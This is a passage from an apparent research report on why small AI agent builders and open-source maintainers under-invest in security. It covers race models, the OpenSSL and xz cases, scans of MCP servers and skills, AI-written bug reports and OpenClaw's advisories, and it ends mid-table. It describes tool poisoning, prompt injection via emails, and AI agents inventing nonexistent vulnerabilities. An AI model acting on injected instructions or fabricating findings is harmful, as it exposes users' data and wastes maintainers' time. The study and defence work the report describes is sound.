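
### Races to build powerful AI

Other theoretical models describe developers racing for a single prize. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

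A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The extra risk of disaster is ε, but it matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

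se/μ = 1/n

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do. The advantage it gains from cutting precautions stays the same.

The paper also has formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 0.5, the three sets of formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

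| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Cutting precautions helps a team a lot when μ is 1 but much less when μ is 5, because at 5 differences in skill usually decide the race. More teams generally mean more danger, except when μ is high and teams know only their own skill. In that case, only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

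The idea of a single prize fits small agent builders badly, because those who reach the market late would usually lose some sales but not the whole market.

The assumption of **harm shared by all** also fits small developers badly, but this mismatch can increase the pressure on them to release before testing. In the race model, a disaster ruins the team that caused it along with everyone else, so even a reckless team has something to fear. When an email agent leaks a client list, most of the loss falls on strangers. If a leak and a successful rival would each do no worse than close the company, the founders have no more reason to fear the leak than the rival.

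*To regulate or not* (2019) changes this assumption. In its model, developers who ignore safety avoid its cost and move faster, but only they bear the risk. This better describes a small company, which could lose its own customers after a failure, though the model leaves out harm to third parties.

Small builders partly match the assumptions about **knowledge of rivals** in Armstrong and colleagues' model. They can see their rivals' features, prices and launch dates, but usually not their tests. When teams in the model know everyone's skill, the leader takes more precautions the further it is ahead of the second team. A small builder might likewise test less when a close competitor appears, but only if being first is worth a lot.

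*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) later modeled how subsidies affect such a race. Developers in the model divide their effort between performance and safety. Making their inputs cheaper can raise or lower safety, depending on whether performance or safety improves faster with more computing power. By the same logic, if a model company gave the two friends free credits, they might spend them on 3,000 test runs or on a more impressive agent. In the paper's model, even subsidizing a developer somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often be harmful.

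Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the danger comes from competition. In the baseline scenario, three leading AI labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed a common rule on research, they would take 69 months, with a much lower risk of catastrophe. The labs hurry because each wants to win a commercial prize and bears only part of the risk that its speed adds.

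Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the other force closes less than 40% of the gap, because the two forces strengthen each other. There is therefore no single correct figure for how much of the gap is due to competition. The same problem would affect any attempt to divide the blame for a small builder's missing tests between rivals and harm that falls on others.

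Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario. The strength of competition in the model is set to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so the result isn't evidence that competition has that much influence. A catastrophe in the model also destroys what every lab stands to gain, whereas an email agent that leaks data wouldn't destroy the potential gains of its developer's rivals.

### Many builders on one rented model

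*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market closer to the two friends' situation. One company supplies a model to several competing firms, each of which builds its own product. A firm pays when its product causes an accident, and it can reduce accidents by spending on safety. The supplier can also make the model safer for everyone.

Accidents raise a firm's costs, so a safer firm can take sales from its rivals. Competition therefore leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. But each firm's safety level falls as more firms enter, because each sells less.

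For example, if the products are moderately similar (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation) and the accident rate falls in proportion to the amount of safety data (β = 1), each of ten firms chooses twice the safety level that would maximize their joint profit, but a third less than each of two firms would choose. With 100 firms, each chooses about 75% less than with two. Jo's formula gives drops of 40% and 80% for the same changes, even though the two models describe competition quite differently. In both models, the number of potential customers is fixed and safety costs a firm the same however many customers it has.

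Tsoy's model also has a supplier whose safety work benefits every firm, so the supplier gains more from it as the number of firms grows. With enough firms, the supplier may do so much safety work that the firms do none themselves. Total safety can fall as the first rivals enter and rise again once there are many.

This fits small builders who rely on the safety training in a rented model. But the supplier can't collect the full value of that training through its fees, so it may do too little of it. Its safety data also help less with a particular firm's task than the firm's own data would.

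The model assumes that firms pay for their accidents, but in the earlier example of a leak, the two friends would bear less than 5% of the loss. The model also covers only modest errors, and it assumes that the firms are alike and that none drives the others out of the market. Tsoy's results therefore apply to many similar builders competing with each other, but not to a small builder competing with a much larger one.

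### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some experimental evidence on how people behave under these pressures. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

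The researchers had predicted that people would choose the safe option more often when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%. People's attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were more than 80% higher if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence was weaker. When both players had just played safe, the estimated effect of race position was statistically significant in one of the two main analyses, and only barely (p = 0.048). Both findings came from exploratory analysis and need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

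Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can show how people respond to a competitor's moves, but not whether they would have been more careful alone. Players also learned what their opponents had just done, while the two friends can see that a rival has launched but not whether it skipped its tests. They might copy what they assume the rival did, and a false belief that everyone skips tests could then spread without anyone checking it.

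### Three pressures called competition

**Many equal rivals** leave each builder with fewer customers and less revenue to pay for tests. This would lead builders to test less, but it gives them little reason to rush. If 50 similar email agents already exist, a team that waits three weeks may face one more competitor, and it loses little beyond three weeks of sales. Security is likely to fall gradually as the market gets more crowded, unless newcomers bring in new customers or the model's supplier does more of the security work.

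If a large company such as OpenAI or Meta seems likely to release a similar agent, a small builder may want to sign up users first. Small builders would then rush releases shortly before the expected launch, even in a market with few other rivals.

The effect on security after the entrant arrives is less clear. If its agent comes with a product people already use, many of its users may never consider another agent. If 60% of users never switch agents and the rest respond to security, Jo's formula gives a level of security 37% lower than if everyone responded, for the same number of firms. But buyers could also start holding small builders to the standard of a large company's well-tested agent. A small builder might give up on the general market and sell to accountants, who have more reason to ask about confidentiality.

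Nobody appears to have measured how small builders' testing changes when a large AI company enters their market. The browser studies don't cover it, and the models by Tsoy and Gan assume competitors of similar size.

**Free projects compete for attention**, not sales. An unpaid author who publishes an agent three weeks late may miss the moment when people would have tried it, shared it and contributed to it. Attention is also very unequal. Among the ten well-known agents whose tests Xiong and colleagues measured, the most popular had about 34 times as many stars as the least popular.

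This is closer to a race for a single prize than ordinary sales are, although second place is still worth something. In Gan's model, labs slow down if they all publish their findings at once, because none can get ahead. Free projects can copy each other's code, but the first to publish can still get the attention. This pressure should therefore lead developers to release quickly and add tests after users arrive.

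Products that are free to users can still be secure. In Jo's data, browsers with an open-source engine, the part that displays web pages, got patches more than 15 days sooner than the others. But these browsers had rich backers, which an unpaid author doesn't have. Google and Apple made two of them, and Mozilla earned around $100 million, more than 90% of it in royalties from search companies.

The experiment with free red-teaming proposed earlier could also help distinguish the three pressures:

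| Pressure | When builders should test least | Likely response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Many equal rivals | Throughout, and less as the market gets more crowded | Accept, because the main obstacle is the cost |
| A large entrant | Just before the expected launch | Refuse if the tests would delay release past that date |
| Attention among free projects | Before the first release, especially while the subject is in the news | Refuse at first, then accept once the project has users |

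Public code histories could provide an easier first check. Researchers could compare the tests in agents released shortly before a large company's announced launch with those in agents released shortly after. A difference wouldn't be conclusive, because news of the launch might attract less experienced builders. Following the same builders across several projects would reduce that problem.

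## What open-source maintenance shows about security without revenue

Much open-source software has no price, no customers to lose and no rival's launch to beat, so it can show how a shortage of money affects security without competition for sales. A project can stay short of money even when thousands of rich companies depend on it.

### Why nobody pays for what everybody uses

A free software component is close to what economists call a public good, because one company's use doesn't leave less for anyone else and the author can't easily exclude people who don't pay.

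Suppose 100 companies use a component, and each loses an average of $5,000 a year to security flaws in it. Hiring a full-time maintainer for $120,000 a year would prevent all these losses. Together the companies would save $500,000, but a company that hired the maintainer alone would pay $120,000 to save $5,000. If all 100 shared the cost, each would pay $1,200. But any one company could keep its $1,200 and still get the safer component as long as the other 99 paid. If enough companies reason this way, nobody hires the maintainer.

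The problem is easier to solve when a few users are very large. A developer who works on the free programs FreeBSD and Varnish wrote in ACM Queue that a dozen companies worldwide are enough to keep a top programmer on a project full time. In the example, each company would pay $10,000. Paying makes sense only for a company that loses at least that much a year to the project's flaws and trusts the other eleven to keep paying.

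The companies in this example could prevent their own losses, whereas Anna's clients had no say in whether the friends tested the email agent.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that websites use to protect passwords and other private data in transit. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, let attackers read passwords and secret keys from servers. The faulty version had been in use for about two years. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites were exposed.

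OpenSSL had very little money for its size. According to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking*, eleven developers donated much of their time, and the foundation that handled the project's contracts had one full-time employee and had received $2,000 in donations the previous year. Walden counts no full-time developers. Nearly 1,500 reported issues were unanswered, and the project had no policy for handling vulnerabilities.

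OpenSSL also earned money from consulting and support contracts, though never more than $1 million a year. According to Communications of the ACM, its fundraiser, Steve Marquess, wrote that it needed at least six full-time people who could look after the code without having to "hustle commercial work". The public-good problem helps explain why the contracts didn't pay for that. A company gets most of the benefit when it pays for a feature it needs, but it shares the benefit of a security review with every other user.

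Competition is a poor explanation for Heartbleed. OpenSSL 1.0.1, the version that introduced the flaw, came out two years after 1.0.0, so its developers were hardly rushing. Better testing might well have caught the flaw. Walden cites work by Wheeler on methods that could find such flaws, including feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks.

The Linux Foundation then started a fund for neglected projects, which paid two OpenSSL developers for three years and covered an outside audit. Donations and commercial income supported two more, so four people were working on the code full time by March 2015, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). The fund also paid for a meeting where the developers drafted a release plan, a style guide and a security policy. The Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* describes the meeting as the team's first in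 15 years.

By the end of 2016, the number of code changes per month had tripled and the team had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Outsiders and developers reported 66 vulnerabilities in the project's whole history before Heartbleed and another 110 by the end of 2019. Walden reasonably treats the increase as a sign of better searching rather than worse code, so a project may have few known flaws only because nobody has looked for them.

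It is harder to tell how much of the improvement the money caused. Walden compared trends in the code in the 25 months before and after February 2015, when large changes began. He first picked that month by looking at the graphs, which makes a sudden jump easier to find, and he had no similar unfunded project to compare against. The money also arrived with publicity, and Marquess told KrebsOnSecurity that outsiders were searching for flaws too. The new policies might have helped even an unpaid team. Still, four people can do far more when paid to work full time than in their evenings, so the money very probably helped.

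It didn't last, though. OpenSSL (2023) describes the Linux Foundation's support as a short-term measure and adds that contracts for specific features never brought in reliable revenue. Sponsorship still varied from year to year, so OpenSSL's public-good problem remained even after Heartbleed.

### xz Utils and the tired maintainer

Funding pays for working hours, but a project also needs people its maintainer can trust. xz Utils is a free set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it since the 2000s, effectively alone and without pay.

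*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from emails and code changes. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes. In spring 2022, other accounts started complaining that Collin was too slow and should hand the project to somebody else. He replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that the complaining accounts are now widely thought to be fakes meant to pressure him into accepting another maintainer.

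By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a first release. In February 2024, Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let the attacker run any command through SSH, a standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor 33 days later, after it had reached test versions of several Linux systems.

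The project lacked competent help, and the attacker had gained control by providing it for more than two years. An unpaid maintainer working alone has little reason to turn away a volunteer like that.

More testing tools wouldn't have fixed this, because free testing helps only if somebody trustworthy sets it up and reads the results. Tan hid the backdoor inside files meant for testing the compression tools. Google already ran free automated tests on xz, but Tan had arranged to receive the bug reports. Tan later switched off a feature in those tests that the backdoor would use, though possibly for an innocent reason.

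The xz case suggests that a salary for one person may not be enough. With a salary, Collin would have had more time, but he would still have needed a second person to check the changes. Because the case was deliberate sabotage, it isn't evidence about how often unpaid authors release before testing.

### What maintainers earn and how they spend their time

Tidelift, a company that passes subscription money from businesses to maintainers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in 2024 and found that 60% were unpaid. Respondents spent an average of 11% of their time on security, up from 4% in 2021. Paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. But Tidelift's business depends on the idea that paying maintainers works, and careful maintainers may find it easier to get paid.

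Pay doesn't automatically lead to security work. In 2020 the Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard surveyed nearly 1,200 open-source contributors, about half of whom had an employer that paid for some of their open-source work. On average, contributors spent less than 3% of their time on security and had little wish to spend much more. One called security a "soul-withering chore". Contributors like these would probably spend an unrestricted grant on more features.

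Developers can ask for donations more easily than they used to. GitHub Sponsors lets users send them money monthly or as a single payment. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) counted 49,148 users who could receive these payments in March 2026, more than three times as many as in June 2022. The count includes anyone who has set up a donation page, whether or not they receive enough to live on.

Maintainers have other problems that money may not solve. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (2024) cites earlier research on abusive messages and shortages of people. People who report vulnerabilities in a hostile way can delay fixes even when they mean well, and the strain leads some maintainers to quit.

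### How well projects repair their flaws

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined 4,080 patches for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They estimated how long each vulnerability had existed by checking when the lines that the patch replaced were last changed. This gives a minimum age, since the vulnerability may be older than the last edit.

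A third of the flaws had been in the code for more than three years. Severe flaws weren't found any sooner than minor ones. Evidently, publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone will inspect it soon.

Once developers knew about a flaw, they usually repaired it in time, with a repair written by the day of public disclosure for 78.8% of the vulnerabilities. About a quarter of the rest were still unrepaired 30 days later. But for more than half of all the vulnerabilities, the repair had been visible in the project's public code for over a week before disclosure, so an attacker who watched the code could learn about the flaw before users knew they needed an update.

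Li and Paxson estimate that about 7% of security repairs did not fully fix the vulnerability and about 5% introduced new errors. Both percentages are minimum estimates, because the researchers could find a second repair only when its description mentioned the first. In a sample they checked by hand, developers took a median of six months to finish an incomplete repair.

The study covers only flaws that somebody reported and repaired, so it leaves out abandoned projects that never fixed anything. It also doesn't separate paid projects from unpaid ones. More than 900 of the vulnerabilities were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and many companies pay people to work on it. Old flaws and bad repairs therefore also occur in projects with paid developers.

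### Whether funding improves security

Most research on funding measures activity, such as the number of code changes, rather than security. *GitHub Sponsors* (2022) cites earlier work in which projects that received donations had a short-term rise in code changes and resolved issues faster. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) reviews several studies and concludes that donations don't consistently increase development.

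Even a consistent increase wouldn't show that donations caused it. Active projects attract donors, so a funded project may already have been busy. News coverage also attracts both donors and volunteers. Researchers would get more convincing evidence by making a randomized offer of funding, like the one proposed earlier for red-teaming, and counting how many planted or later-discovered flaws each group fixed.

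OpenSSL remains the best case for funding. Unlike money from a donation button, its funding paid for full-time work over several years and came from people who wanted better security.

Donations might help many packages if donors chose the right few to fund. Tsakpinis and colleagues modeled how changes in maintenance spread through 718,750 packages in the main directory of Python software. About 719 packages, or 0.1%, accounted for about 80% of the effect. One full-time maintainer for each, at the $120,000 used earlier, would cost about $86 million a year. However, the model scores a package on its recent activity, so it identifies where maintenance matters most but doesn't show that paying for it would remove vulnerabilities.

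An extension by a small developer would almost never be among the 719, so a fund that concentrated on those 719 could protect a great deal of software without helping the stranger who wrote the two friends' video-meeting server.

### Flaws in MCP servers and skills

Researchers have scanned very large numbers of agent extensions, and their results look very inconsistent. Three of the studies cover MCP servers: *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) and *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026). *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cover skills.

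| Study | Extensions | What scanners flagged | What further checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 servers | 7.2% with ordinary vulnerabilities | No correction in the headline figure |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers | 11.1% with a serious weakness | About 7.6% after removing false alarms |
| Chen and colleagues | 64,611 servers | 96.89% "risky" | Under half of sampled alerts were real |
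| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills | 26.1% with a "vulnerability" | 86.7% of alerts matched human labels |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 skills | 6.0% to 46.8%, depending on the directory | 0.52% of 2,887 flagged cases stayed suspicious |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate malware, careless code, and risky habits such as asking for more access than a skill needs. Only 5.2% of skills had patterns they considered severe. Their scanner also flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, which naturally contain attack tools.

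Holzbauer and colleagues looked for malicious skills by checking whether each flagged skill fitted the project around it. A skill that reads passwords, for example, would look normal inside a password manager. Only 15 of the 2,887 combinations of skill and project still looked suspicious after this check. That is good evidence that most authors aren't malicious, but the check wouldn't reveal insecure code written by an honest author.

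Kraishan's figure is probably the most useful for a builder choosing an MCP server. He labeled 294 of the scanner's alerts by hand, found 56% were real, and corrected the results separately for each kind of flaw. He found no obvious case of tool poisoning, in which an extension's description contains hidden instructions to the model. Hasan and colleagues report tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers, but an earlier version of their study describes a scan of only 83 servers, so that percentage may be based on four or five cases.

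By far the most common serious weakness was a server that accepted connections without checking who was connecting. Kraishan traces it mainly to a few lines in the templates that authors start from. Changing those lines costs an author very little money. If the templates' maintainers made the safe setting the default, thousands of later authors would be protected without doing anything.

Developers are actively maintaining MCP servers, though evidently without focusing on security, so neglect isn't the main explanation either. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that Hasan and colleagues found MCP servers were more active than older open-source projects and had similar code-quality problems. Half of the projects in Kraishan's census had changed within the previous 16 days, but recent maintenance made no measurable difference to the chance of a serious weakness.

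Their response to reported flaws is mixed. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Developers gave 62% of them high priority and took an average of 37 days to fix the ones they repaired. The unrepaired ones had been public for an average of 92 days when the study ended. Four of 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable, roughly the failure rate that Li and Paxson found in older software.

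None of this evidence isolates the effect of money. The sample in the earlier version of Hasan and colleagues' paper would allow a better test, because it included 61 servers that companies maintained for their own products and 522 others.

### What a small builder inherits

The two friends' agent is only as safe as the extensions it uses. If 7.6% of MCP servers have a serious weakness, an agent with five servers chosen at random has about a 33% chance of including at least one that does, and an agent with ten has about a 55% chance. Builders don't choose at random, but choosing popular servers offers only modest protection. Kraishan found that popular servers were somewhat safer than others of the same size and age, but they also tended to be larger, and larger servers had more weaknesses.

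A flaw in an extension can do as much damage as a flaw in the harness, because the extension often has access to the same files and accounts. Half of the vulnerabilities in the sample by Shi, Fu and colleagues allowed command injection, in which the server passes text from the model, such as a file name, to the operating system in a way that lets an attacker add a command. The attacker could put the command in an email, and if the model passed that text on, the server would run it.

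Extensions that are harmless separately can also be unsafe together. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) gives the example of an email-listing server whose description tells the model to use another tool to remove an email from the inbox. If a second extension offered a tool with the same name, the model might call the wrong one. Neither author could find this fault by testing their own extension, so the builder who combines the extensions has to look for it.

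Changes after testing make this harder. Among servers with more than one version in the official registry, Kraishan found that 40.6% had changed their description or destination without changing their name or other identifiers. About 370 servers had moved their online address to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a user's agent gets no warning either way. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had altered or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version, and that the share of remote servers still working fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

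The friends could pin a downloaded extension, which means keeping the exact version they tested. This prevents surprise changes but also blocks fixes, so somebody has to watch for security advisories, the public notices that describe a flaw and its fix. Pinning doesn't work for a server that runs on the author's own machine.

An abandoned extension can be a greater security risk than one that is still changing. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub projects that an outsider could take over and that skill directories still pointed to. These projects affected 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. An attacker who took over one of these projects wouldn't need to spend two years winning a maintainer's trust, as Jia Tan did.

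A careful review of a shared extension is a public good too, so each builder who uses the extension has a reason to wait for someone else to review it. *MCP-Eco* (2026) links servers to the projects that use them through 9,200 declarations in the projects' settings. Such data could help a fund or directory decide which servers to review first.

Builders can protect themselves against some flaws without the extension author's help. Shi, Fu and colleagues wrote a program that adds security warnings to tool descriptions and makes the model reconsider each action before taking it. In tests with GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from 56.6% to 0.04%, and reconsidering alone cut it to 2.2%. The researchers wrote the 792 attacks themselves, so a real attacker might do better. But a small builder needs little more than extra model calls to use the method.

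### Bug reports written by AI

Maintainers have long had mixed feelings about outside bug reports. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), interviewees valued having many people search for flaws that maintainers couldn't find alone. AI has made such reports very easy to write, but maintainers still have to read them.

curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, is the best-known case. It began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019 and eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in January 2026 that more than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. Many of the false ones were fluent AI text about flaws that didn't exist. The project stopped paying at the end of that month to remove the reason for sending them.

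*Hunt Them All*, by the security company Trend Micro, shows how large this problem could become for agent extensions. An AI agent searched 19,000 MCP servers and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent removed those that were obviously made up, leaving just over 15,000. A third agent, using a different model, then checked a random 2,287 of these and kept only 438. At that rate, about one in six of the original findings would survive, before any human had checked them. If maintainers had received all 17,558 and spent two hours checking each one, the work would have occupied one person for about 17 years.

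Good reports soon became common too. In autumn 2025, a researcher sent curl a long list of AI-assisted findings that led to around 50 fixes. In January 2026, OpenSSL fixed 12 vulnerabilities, all of which the security company AISLE had found with AI. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel, wrote that its security team was receiving five to ten reports a day in early 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

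Accurate reports can be more work than false ones. Suppose a maintainer with 20 free hours a month receives ten reports. Each takes two hours to check, and each genuine flaw takes another six hours to repair:

| Share of reports that are genuine | Checking | Repairing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 hours | 3 hours | 23 hours |
| 50% | 20 hours | 30 hours | 50 hours |

In the first case, the maintainer spends nearly all the available time on work that doesn't make the software safer. In the second, the software could become much safer, but the maintainer falls 30 hours further behind every month. Attackers can use similar AI tools to find the same flaws, so a backlog of real vulnerabilities is dangerous even if nobody publishes it.

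Someone who reports a flaw can help by sending a tested fix. If reviewing each one took two hours instead of six, the total in the second case would fall to 30 hours. That is still more time than this maintainer has. After the xz backdoor, a sole maintainer also has good reason to read a stranger's code slowly.

AI companies have offered money as well as tools. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others for open-source security, partly to help maintainers handle AI-generated reports. In April Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using a new model to find flaws in important software, and $4 million in donations to open-source organizations. The credits pay for finding flaws, which AI has already made cheap, while cash can pay people to check and repair them. The $12.5 million would employ about 104 full-time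 maintainers for a year at $120,000 each.

A project with several trusted maintainers and some paid time will probably benefit from vulnerability reports, because its maintainers can divide the work and attackers can no longer use the flaws they fix. A project with one unpaid maintainer may be better off if reporters agree to send fewer findings, starting with the most serious, and include a fix with each. Someone also has to notice that the project needs help. The median MCP server in Kraishan's census has one star on GitHub, so it is unlikely to be on anyone's list of critical projects.

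## OpenClaw: a one-person project that grew faster than its security

xz Utils had one maintainer for more than a decade before an attacker took an interest in it. OpenClaw, an agent that also started with one unpaid developer, went from its first line of code to 100,000 stars on GitHub in about ten weeks, and attackers arrived before the ten weeks were over.

### From weekend tool to foundation

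Peter Steinberger, a developer in Vienna, started OpenClaw in November 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced its names through its public code history and found that on November 24 it was called Warelay, a "WhatsApp Relay" for sending and answering messages from a computer. It soon became an agent that, according to Fortune (2026), runs on the user's own computer, takes orders through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, manages email and controls a web browser.

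By January the agent was called Clawdbot. Steinberger explains in *Introducing OpenClaw* that "Clawd" was a pun on Claude, and that lawyers for Anthropic, which makes Claude, politely asked him to reconsider. He changed the name to Moltbot on January 27 and to OpenClaw a few days later. The project's popularity surged in the same weeks. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) counted more than 85,000 stars in about a week. Steinberger's announcement of the final name put the total above 100,000 and reported 2 million visitors in one week. Willison counted 196,000 stars and 600 contributors before the project was three months old.

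Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February. In his post announcing the move, he wrote that he had never expected his "playground project" to attract so much attention. People were asking how to invest, but he had already spent 13 years building a company and didn't want to build another. OpenClaw would move to a foundation instead.

That summer, OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* announced a nonprofit with its first full-time team of six engineers and four other staff. The University of Michigan is its largest donor, and OpenAI is another major donor. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while working for OpenAI. The project had about 388,000 stars by August 26, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). By late November, OpenClaw's blog was presenting an edition for companies and a Microsoft product built on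 the code.

### What researchers found in the code

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 security advisories that appeared between January 31 and April 15, 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by mid-February. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, while developers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and 247 more came by mid-April.

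| Part of the agent | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the other parts and checks who is asking | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands the agent may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Code that carries out the model's tool requests | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox meant to isolate the agent's actions | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of skills and plugins | 28 | 6.0% |
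| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. Many of the messaging flaws came from the way OpenClaw checked who was allowed to give the agent orders. The code for each of the 15 messaging services it connected to made its own check, and these checks often relied on details that a sender could change, such as a name. Suwansathit and colleagues also describe three flaws, none rated critical, that together give an outsider control of the computer.

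Nearly all of these are software mistakes of a kind that existed long before agents. Only 11 advisories concern text that could mislead the model, but the attacks by Bai and colleagues showed that prompt injection is more than a minor risk. Advisories normally describe flaws that somebody can fix in the code, and a model's tendency to follow instructions in a hostile email is rarely one of them.

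The project also published fewer than half of the reports it received. OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, written by Steinberger, counts 1,309 reports between January 10 and April 30. The project published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labeled critical, it published 14. On average, about 12 reports arrived each day. At an hour each, reading them would have taken more than one person's working day, before any fixes.

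### Installations open to the internet

In January the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found OpenClaw control panels that anyone on the internet could enter. According to Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched*, there were hundreds of them, and O'Reilly could read months of private chats, copy login keys, send messages as the owner and run commands on the owner's machine. The agent trusted any connection that seemed to come from the same computer, and a network setup mistake could make outside connections look local.

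Other counts are far higher. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found tens of thousands of agent installations exposed online and open to takeover. The gap probably comes from what each count includes. The count in the hundreds covered control panels that a setup mistake had left without a working login, while the tens of thousands could include installations with other flaws. Neither count measures how many owners attackers robbed.

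Steinberger and his contributors fixed known flaws quickly. In February, SecurityWeek checked version 2026.2.17 against the public list of vulnerabilities and found no unfixed flaws. But OpenClaw runs on its users' machines, so a fix helped only those who updated. A huge number of older copies were still in use, and attackers were still exploiting them.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub, the project's directory of skills, let people publish without a security review. The first known attackers used it in the week of the surge. A typical malicious skill was presented as a tool for trading cryptocurrency or summarizing videos, and its instructions required the user to install another program first. That program stole passwords, cryptocurrency keys and other credentials.

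Published counts of malicious OpenClaw skills differ widely, and some changed within days. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reported at least 14 uploaded between January 27 and 29, citing the research group OpenSourceMalware. The group raised its figure for those three days to 28 in an updated post, *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), and found hundreds more from the days after. By February 2, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) had also detected hundreds. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported more than 200. The security company Koi (2026) checked the whole directory, and Hackread's *17% of 3rd-Party Add-Ons for OpenClaw Used in Crypto Theft* (2026) reported an analysis by the antivirus company Bitdefender.

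| Source | Period in 2026 | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThaiCERT | January 27 to February 1 | More than 230 | Skills found on ClawHub and GitHub |
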